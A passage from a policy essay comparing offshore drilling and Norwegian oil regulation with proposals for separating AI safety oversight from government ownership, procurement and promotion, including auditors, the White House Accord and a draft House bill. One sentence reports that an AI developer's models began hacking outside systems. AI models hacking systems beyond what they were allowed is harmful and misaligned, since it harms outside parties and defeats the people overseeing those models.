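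Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program describes six years of improving oversight that peaked at the end of the Obama administration. The Trump administration then appointed Scott Angelle, a former Louisiana oil and gas regulator who had run unsuccessfully for governor and Congress, to head the safety bureau. He was the bureau's fourth chief since its creation and led changes that eased the Obama-era rules, including those on blowout preventers, according to E&E News' *'Broken' Interior agency struggles 10 years after Gulf spill*. Michael Bromwich, who had overseen the break-up of MMS, said that Angelle was "of, from and with the Gulf".

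A separate safety bureau gave the president another post to fill, and a president who wanted more drilling could appoint someone who agreed. Public concern might have discouraged this, but Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* describes how that concern faded after the spill while political pressure for development grew again.

The Gulf has had no second blowout of that size, but this is weak evidence that oversight improved. Companies reported 79 losses of well control there between 1996 and 2009, and none led to a comparable spill. Such disasters are so rare that a lax regulator could go decades without one.

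### The merger of 2026

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* (2026) on 10 July 2026. It created the agency but kept royalty collection separate to avoid conflicts of interest over revenue. Burgum saw no similar reason to separate leasing from safety, and argued that reviews of the disaster had blamed failures by companies rather than the organisation of MMS.

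The commission blamed the companies for the blowout, but it also found that mixing duties at MMS had caused "internal tensions and a confusion of goals" and made the agency more vulnerable to outside pressure. Royalties are also the less sensitive part of the revenue, because they are due on oil that companies are already producing, whereas leasing decides how much drilling there will be. If the prospect of stricter safety rules had made companies bid 2% less in the 2008 Alaskan sale, the government would have lost $52 million, more than twice what MMS later had for a year of inspections.

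The efficiency argument for reuniting the two bureaus is more convincing. They shared offices in New Orleans, California, Alaska and the Washington area, and had overlapping staff but separate managers and computer systems. According to Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), energy lawyer Jim Noe said that people had discussed reunification ever since the split and that oil companies had not pressed for it.

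Inspectors carried out about 11,980 inspections of nearly 1,300 offshore oil and gas structures in 2025, or about nine per structure. The Interior Department cited the figure as evidence of the workload, but the count does not show how many violations inspectors found or whether companies fixed them, which GAO had been unable to trace in 2012. The new administration's director has nine months to set "clear internal lines of authority" for safety enforcement, which will determine whether a leasing manager can overrule an inspector, and a year to report on improvements to inspection.

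Two days before Burgum signed, senior Democrats in both houses had asked GAO to investigate whether the merger would weaken oversight, according to the Office of Rep. Jared Huffman's *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026). Burgum did not need their votes, because Salazar had divided MMS by secretarial order and a later secretary could reverse most of the division in the same way. Undoing the nuclear split of 1974 would require an act of Congress. By November the merged agency had held its first sale of seabed mining leases, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Auctions Deep Sea Mining Areas at 20 Cents Per Acre* (2026).

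### Norway's three bodies

Norway's problem was harder because its government wanted to own an oil company as well as tax and regulate the industry. In 1972 its parliament created a state company, Statoil, to take part in oil production, and a Petroleum Directorate to provide technical expertise and oversee every company, including Statoil. A ministry set policy and awarded licences. Most of the state's oil income now goes into a wealth fund that invests abroad as a passive shareholder.

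The timing helped because Statoil was a new company with few staff and no allies to defend its privileges, and the government had little oil income to lose by regulating strictly. Norway was short of experts but found some abroad. Farouk al-Kasim, an Iraqi geologist whom the industry ministry had hired in 1968, helped design the system.

The division of tasks left some problems unsolved. Statoil grew so powerful that in 1985 the government took direct ownership of much of its share of the oil fields. A few years later, the company's chief executive lost his job over huge cost overruns at the Mongstad refinery. *Norway's Evolving Champion*, a study by Thurber and Istad from PESD, an energy research programme at Stanford University, describes Norway's record as messy and political. It attributes the country's success to much more than a formula for dividing up tasks, and credits a system of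 governance that was strong enough to restrain Statoil at a few important moments.

Until 2004 Norway's Petroleum Directorate managed oil resources and regulated safety, a combination that the United States restored in 2026. But the directorate answered to the oil ministry on resources and to the ministry responsible for labour on safety. Politicians responsible for workers' safety gain little from higher oil production and can expect blame when workers die. The arrangement stayed in place after the *Alexander L. Kielland*, a floating platform that housed oil workers, capsized in 1980, killing 123 people. The government moved safety regulation to a new Petroleum Safety Authority on 1 January 2004, though no disaster had forced the change. The new authority answered only to the labour ministry, and it recovers part of its costs from the companies it supervises.

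The Norwegian state still owns 67% of Equinor, which was called Statoil until 2018, so the authority regularly inspects a company that its own government controls. In May 2010, a month after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, Statoil lost control of a well at its Gullfaks C platform. The authority concluded publicly that only chance had prevented a blowout below the seabed or an explosion, and it ordered the company to improve how it planned wells. This is good evidence that the authority will confront a state-controlled company. But in 2019 Norway's auditor general criticised the authority for not always checking that companies had corrected faults, and for being reluctant to use its stronger powers. It was also lenient with private companies, so state ownership is probably not the cause. Strong trade unions, which help shape the safety rules, may also deserve some credit for Norway's results.

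### Whether other countries could copy Norway

Development agencies began recommending Norway's division of responsibilities to other oil producers. African countries that found oil more recently, including Ghana, Kenya and Uganda, received a "remarkably similar set of institutional reforms", according to *Assessing the Impact of the Oil Governance Agenda on Africa's New Producers* (2021).

Thurber, Hults and Heller (2011) tested the advice in *Exporting the 'Norwegian Model'*. They compared ten countries that had organised their oil industries in very different ways, and asked whether those that separated the commercial, policy and regulatory roles had done better. Separation turned out not to be necessary for success. Its value depended on two conditions, the strength of the country's institutions and the amount of political competition:

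| | Strong institutions | Weak institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Political rivals can win power | Separation works, as in Norway | Hardest case: no one can control the whole industry, but separation rarely takes hold |
| Leaders face little challenge | One body can often do all three jobs, though a change of leader may upset this | One body may do better until the country has more skilled people |

*The Limits of Institutional Design in Oil Sector Governance*, an earlier version covering eight countries, uses Nigeria as an example of the hardest case. It recommends gradually improving skills there instead of redesigning its institutions again.

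Skilled staff matter because a regulator cannot check an oil company's plans without people who understand them. Three bodies need three teams of engineers, lawyers and accountants, and a country with few such people spreads them too thinly. In many countries the state oil company also pays better than the civil service, so a separate regulator has more trouble attracting and keeping skilled staff. Political competition probably matters because somebody must want to use the regulator's findings, and a ruler who faces no opposition can ignore an awkward report or replace its author.

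These results concern how well countries produced oil and collected money from it, so they do not show whether separation prevents accidents. A single body may raise output effectively and still fail to stop an unsafe well. Ten countries are also too few to distinguish the effect of organisation from those of geology, wealth and history.

Heller and Marcel (2012), in *Institutional Design in Low-Capacity Oil Hotspots*, applied the same question to countries with few resources, including Angola, Ghana, Sierra Leone and Timor-Leste. They scored each country from 1 to 5 on the quality of its administration, its people's education and skills, and its knowledge of the oil industry, and classed it as low-capacity if at least two scores were 1 or 2. These countries did better technically and economically when they concentrated their resources in the national oil company. But too much concentration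 made it harder to hold the company to account, and separation improved accountability where it became established. Some countries may be able to support a separate regulator by borrowing outside expertise, as Norway had done.

Other countries may prefer to build up one body first and divide it later. Heller and Marcel think this can succeed only if other institutions are strong enough to check the oil company by the time the government divides it. That is difficult, because by then the company may employ most of the people who could staff a regulator, and it will have more political allies than Statoil had in 1972.

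## Ways to keep AI safety oversight separate

Norway separated its oil regulator from its state oil company by choice. In some other industries, a treaty or EU law requires a similar separation. Article 8(2) of the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires member countries to ensure "an effective separation between the functions of the regulatory body" and those of any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Because it mentions use, the rule covers states that run or buy nuclear power as well as those that promote it. Member countries review one another's reports every three years, but they cannot penalise a government that does not comply.

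European governments once owned most telephone companies, and some have kept shares. The EU's 2018 telecoms code requires governments that "retain ownership or control" of an operator to ensure "effective structural separation" between regulating the industry and managing their stake in the operator. The code also gives the heads of national regulators terms of at least three years, and forbids governments to dismiss them unless they no longer meet conditions set in law beforehand.

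The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, recommends "a clear separation between the state's ownership function and other state functions" that affect state-owned companies, especially market regulation. Its guidelines are not binding, and they are aimed at companies the state controls, so a 5% non-voting stake would probably fall outside them.

The EU's AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and without bias, but it has no rule for states that own shares in AI developers. France, for example, must keep its telecoms regulator separate from the management of its shares in the operator Orange, but no equivalent rule covers its shares in Mistral.

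### Where governments test AI models

Most government bodies that test AI models cannot regulate them. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, described the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies with a safety mandate and no regulatory powers. The EU's AI Office tests models too, but it also enforces the law. All of the bodies in this table belong to an institution that promotes AI:

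| Body | Parent institution | What else the parent does | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US Commerce Department | Negotiated the Intel stake, issues export licences | Voluntary testing, though the department can impose export controls |
| UK AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Promotes AI and supports British AI firms | Voluntary testing |
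| EU AI Office | European Commission | Funds large AI computing centres | Can demand documents, fine developers and withdraw models |

Politicians have less reason to pressure a tester that cannot block a product, but they can still redirect it. In 2025 ministers in Britain and the United States dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names and changed the institutes' priorities without needing a new law. Companies also have some influence, because the institutes need their cooperation to see a model before its release. Araujo and colleagues note a criticism that this close relationship, though productive, might affect the institutes' impartiality.

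The AI Office has more protection from national governments, but it has a conflict of interest inside the European Commission. The same department runs the office and the plan for AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres. A commissioner who wants European companies to fill those centres may not welcome an order against one of those companies.

### An independent regulator and the president's power to dismiss it

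Congress could create a separate agency for AI with its own legal powers, as it did for civilian reactors in 1974. Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), by former Federal Communications Commission chair Tom Wheeler and former Justice Department antitrust chief Bill Baer, calls for "an expert federal agency" to set binding rules for AI companies. Wheeler and Baer worry mainly that a few companies hold too much power, but such an agency would also reduce the government's own conflicts of interest. If it owned no shares, bought no AI services for other departments and had no duty to promote the industry, its leaders could not trade a safety decision for a better contract or a higher share price.

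A president could still dismiss those leaders. For ninety years, Congress had let presidents remove members of many regulatory commissions only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ended that protection for the Federal Trade Commission in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had fired the commission's two Democratic members because their service did not fit his priorities.

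Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a 6–3 majority, reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who has to exercise it through subordinates, and that voters cannot hold him responsible for the actions of subordinates he cannot remove. The majority concluded that the commission exercises executive power because it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, so the president must be able to remove its members at will.

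The Court also doubted that protected officials become neutral experts, arguing that freedom from the president often brings only "increased subservience" to Congress. This argument has some merit, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed its inspection system in 2000 after a senator threatened its budget. But Congress has 535 members who disagree with one another, and most of them have no role in a deal between the president and an AI company.

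The ruling concerned one agency, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that, under its reasoning, the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of commissions without cause. Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission are probably among them, because the commission writes binding rules and licenses reactors. The Court had already let Trump dismiss members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission before the ruling, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

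The Federal Reserve, the central bank, is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided 5–4 the same day, the Court kept in place an order that stops Trump from removing Fed governor Lisa Cook while her case continues, according to Ballotpedia. The exception rests on the history of American central banking, which would not apply to an AI regulator.

Congress can still make a commission harder for a president to control. The Congressional Research Service lists Senate approval of its members, a minimum number present before it can act, and a supermajority for decisions, which would require a vote from the other party. These rules help prevent a president from forcing a decision through, but they also make it easier to block the commission from deciding anything.

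The effect of a deadlock would depend on whether developers needed the agency's approval before releasing an AI model. If they did, an agency without enough members to act would keep new models off the market. If they could release a model unless the agency objected, a president could end oversight by leaving seats empty. The June 2026 order on frontier models requires no permit, so a president could do this to a commission added to the present system.

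The Court left open whether members of a body with no executive power could still be protected from dismissal. Such a body could investigate accidents and publish recommendations, as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board does for weapons sites. American law therefore seems to prevent an oversight body from having both the power to give orders and protection from dismissal.

### A passive fund or a ban on ownership

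A government that wants shares in an AI company can keep them away from the officials who regulate it. Kalash would put them in a ring-fenced public fund, separate from any ministry that regulates, buys or uses AI. Under that rule, the Treasury could not have held General Motors shares while writing the tax notice that raised their price. The fund's voting rights would be capped or suspended, and it would either have no board seats or fill them with independent trustees who had a narrow financial mandate. The government would promise no automatic rescue if the company failed.

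Norway's wealth fund is the best-known example of a state holding shares at arm's length. The central bank manages it under a mandate from the finance ministry. The fund votes its shares, but it owns only small stakes in companies and invests only abroad. Investing abroad probably does the most to prevent a conflict of interest, because the Norwegian government has little to do with regulating most of the companies. An American fund with stakes in American laboratories would not have this protection.

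A state could spread its investments widely, as Norway does. If its fund held a 5% stake in OpenAI, a 2% fall in the company's value would lose the fund $0.85 billion. That is 2% of a fund that holds nothing else, but about 0.04% of a $2 trillion fund, roughly the size of Norway's. Taxpayers would lose the same amount either way, but the managers of the larger fund would hardly notice.

A passive fund does not remove the political reasons for leniency. The president who negotiated the stake would still want it to succeed, and would still appoint the regulators. If the fund paid a yearly dividend to every household, as some of its supporters hope, millions of voters would gain a reason to oppose strict rules. Congress may also find it easier to protect the fund's managers from dismissal than the leaders of the regulator, which is the more important body, because holding shares does not involve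 giving orders to private companies. Courts have not tested that distinction.

Huddleston and DeHaven would ban all federal stakes in AI companies. They argue that even honest officials could not solve the problem, because investors would look for signs that a company had Washington's approval, and start-ups would hire lobbyists to get it. A ban would remove the government's interest as a shareholder, but it would also give up the public's claim on the industry's profits and any chance of using shareholder votes to stop a dangerous project.

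A ban on shares alone would be easy to avoid. Sarvam AI gave the Indian government debentures that convert into shares, Nvidia pays Washington part of its revenue from sales to China, and the Westinghouse deal gives the US government a share of payouts to the owners. An effective ban would have to cover any payment that rises with a company's value or with the sales that officials approve. Even that ban would not limit the powers the US government used against Anthropic. Huddleston and DeHaven would limit those powers too, in favour of transparent, voluntary frameworks. The framework that followed the June order, however, was secret.

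### Firewalls, recusal and disclosure

A procurement firewall separates a company's government buyers from the officials who judge its safety. The Pentagon formally had one, but Emil Michael assessed the risk from Anthropic while negotiating its contract, and an appeals court upheld the result under a different law. Congress could strengthen the firewall by writing it into every relevant statute and cancelling any assessment by an official who took part in the negotiations. This would not stop a president from ordering every agency to drop a supplier, as Trump did.

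A firewall also does not address the government's dependence on a supplier, because a regulator would know that half the government runs on one company's model even without hearing from the purchasing office. A second supplier is a better remedy. Kalash would also require open tenders with audit trails. Companies that run critical public services would have to guarantee continuity and place safety documents or essential infrastructure in escrow with a third party.

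A US criminal statute bars federal officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own financial interests or those of close family. It does not treat the government's investment as the official's own, so a commerce secretary who negotiated a stake in a company may also decide whether to restrict its products. The statute does not apply to the president. Congress could also require officials who negotiate a stake in an AI developer, or a contract with one, to stay out of decisions about its models for several years. In the present administration this would exclude some of the most senior people working on AI, which is partly the aim, but they could still influence decisions because their deputies would know what they wanted.

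Disclosure makes interference easier to detect. An agency could publish its staff's recommendation, the final decision, the reasons for any difference, and a record of contacts with the White House and other departments. The public learned of specialists' doubts about emergency cooling in reactors from internal memos that the Atomic Energy Commission's opponents obtained. Officials can avoid leaving written records by using the telephone, and secrecy rules would cover much of the evidence about cyberattacks. But the agency could still publish a record of who called whom and when, which would reveal very little about a model's weaknesses.

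### The White House Accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls on companies to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

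The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). On the same day, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, which is a reason to want a check from outside the company.

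The Accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies promised to form their internal teams, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by then. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

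Anthropic's safety deadlines came out of a meeting with a White House task force on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs include Michael, who had written the case for treating Anthropic as a security risk, and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025. The commission is investigating both Anthropic and OpenAI. The task force brings together a customer, an enforcement agency and the White House, but no member is responsible only for safety.

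Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design the controls, or agree a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main dangers, and still keep its promise. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships in advance, state what they did not examine and accept outside review of their work. The Accord does omit these rules, though Desai's firm sells such audits and would gain from them.

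An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether it matters that a company both chooses and pays its auditor. Factories there hired the firms that measured their pollution. In a study published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. At the remaining factories, auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone.

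AI companies could likewise pay into a common pool, from which a separate body would appoint the auditors. This system would be harder to run than in Gujarat because few organisations can test a frontier model, and many of those already work with the AI companies. AI auditors also have no equivalent of a legal limit on smoke. Much of their work is judging whether a company has looked hard enough for dangers nobody has yet seen, and an auditor who favours the company can be lenient about that without reporting false numbers.

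### What the Great American AI Act draft would set up

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would require outside audits of developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's threshold for training operations is a tenth of that. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the bill, which is a discussion draft dated 2 June.

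The draft would require the commerce secretary to establish CAISI as a body in law and appoint its director. The centre would license private auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organisations. Each large developer would have to hire one, give it access to staff and unredacted records, and undergo an audit every six months. The auditor would judge both whether the company's safety plan was adequate and whether the company had followed it. If the auditor learned that a favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to tell the centre.

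| | White House Accord | Draft Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The company | The company, from a list of licensed firms |
| Who pays | The company | The company |
| Rules on independence | None | Independence from the AI industry, disclosure of funding |
| Who receives the findings | A committee of the company's board | CAISI, and state attorneys general who ask |
| Timing | No date for finishing | Every six months |
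| Penalty for the company | None | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

Licensing partly makes up for letting companies choose their auditors. The centre would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had approved turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe, so an auditor that was lenient to please one client could lose all its clients. Auditors would face almost no other penalty, because the draft protects them from lawsuits over such a catastrophe unless they committed wilful misconduct. Without that protection, few firms might accept the work.

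The draft requires auditors to be independent of the AI industry, but it does not make their supervisor, CAISI, independent of the government's interests. CAISI would stay in the department that negotiated the Intel stake. The secretary would choose its director, who would need no Senate approval and have no fixed term. Its purposes would include speeding up the adoption of AI as well as reducing national security risks. Congress ended this combination of promotion and safety oversight in nuclear regulation in 1974.

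The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risks from the "lawful activity of the Federal Government". An auditor would examine whether a model could help a terrorist build a weapon, but not what the Pentagon might lawfully do with it. That would exclude the uses at the center of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

The centre could refer violations for prosecution but could not block a release. A fine of $1 million a day would be less than 1% of OpenAI's revenue, about $137 million a day at its November rate. Another clause bars any government from regulating an activity by using information about it that companies give the centre. If courts applied this clause to audit reports, it would defeat much of the purpose of collecting them.

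The draft would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029. The American institute had $10 million for 2024–25, according to Araujo and colleagues. The centre could also charge developers and auditors fees. But the main provisions would expire three years after the Act became law, and the first audits would not be due until the end of the first year. Each company would face only four or five audits before Congress had to decide whether to renew the system, and the industry could lobby against renewal.

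*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a similar plan. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that chose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. Ball wants several bodies to compete because nobody yet knows which methods work best. Competition could also reward the least demanding certifier, a danger he tries to limit through government oversight. The House draft gives legal protection to auditors instead. Developers could still be sued, which keeps one check that a government friendly to them cannot easily remove.

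### Courts and state attorneys general

Courts are better at stopping a government from being too harsh than from being too lenient. Anthropic could sue over the supply-chain label because the label harmed it, and a judge struck down one version. A company that benefits from leniency has no reason to sue, and members of the public often cannot show that a missing inspection injured them. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has presumed that judges cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule. Congress can change this by letting citizens sue, as it did for air pollution, though the Justice Department now argues that the department can end such cases.

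State attorneys general do not answer to the president, and voters elect most of them. They have their own conflicts of interest, since states compete for data centres and state pension funds own technology shares. But the fifty states are unlikely to all want leniency for the same company at the same time.

Under the House draft, state attorneys general could request incident and audit reports, and could sue for the same penalties as the federal government. If the US attorney general then sued over the same violations, the state's case would pause until the federal one ended. It could resume if the federal government dropped its case without a binding decision. This would prevent the federal government from ending a state's case by filing its own and abandoning it, though a slow federal case or a lenient settlement could have a similar effect.

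In return, states would lose the power to pass or enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. This would probably displace parts of California's 2025 law on frontier models, which the state's attorney general enforces. States could still apply their general laws and regulate how companies offer and use AI products. The loss would matter most if a federal government with a stake in AI stopped enforcing its own rules, because states could not write replacements for three years.

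### The case against separation

A separate AI regulator would have trouble finding experts. The National Security Agency knows more than any new civilian body could about how attackers use software flaws, and much of that knowledge is secret. To attract engineers, the House draft would let CAISI pay technical staff up to the vice president's salary, which is still far less than leading researchers earn at AI laboratories. It would also require the centre to consult the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies. A regulator can consult departments with other interests and still keep the final decision, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does when it uses the Energy Department's laboratories. This arrangement fails if the regulator has too few experts to question the advice it receives.

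Ball argues that a central government regulator would be too slow to keep up with changes in AI. Rules based on the computing power used to train a model missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from later rounds of training. The House draft also counts that later training, but another change in technique could make its threshold obsolete. This is a strong argument against putting technical thresholds in a statute, but a weaker one against a separate agency, because a department that also promotes AI has to update its rules just as often.

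Separating oversight from other government functions can also reduce a regulator's leverage. The Commerce Department won testing commitments from Anthropic while the company was waiting for it to lift export controls. A testing body with no other powers could only have asked for voluntary cooperation. But a regulator with legal authority to demand documents and test models, like the EU's AI Office, does not need contracts or export licences as leverage. The problem therefore arises mainly when a government creates a separate body without enforcement powers.

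A safety regulator needs to be able to act quickly in an emergency. The Commerce Department took two Claude models off the market within hours, while a commission that needed a quorum and a vote might have taken days. Aviation law allows both fast action and independent review. The FAA can suspend an airline's or a pilot's certificate immediately, but the holder can appeal to the separate National Transportation Safety Board, which must decide within 60 days. Congress could similarly let the Commerce Department stop a dangerous model at once and require a separate body to confirm or cancel the order soon afterwards, under published criteria.
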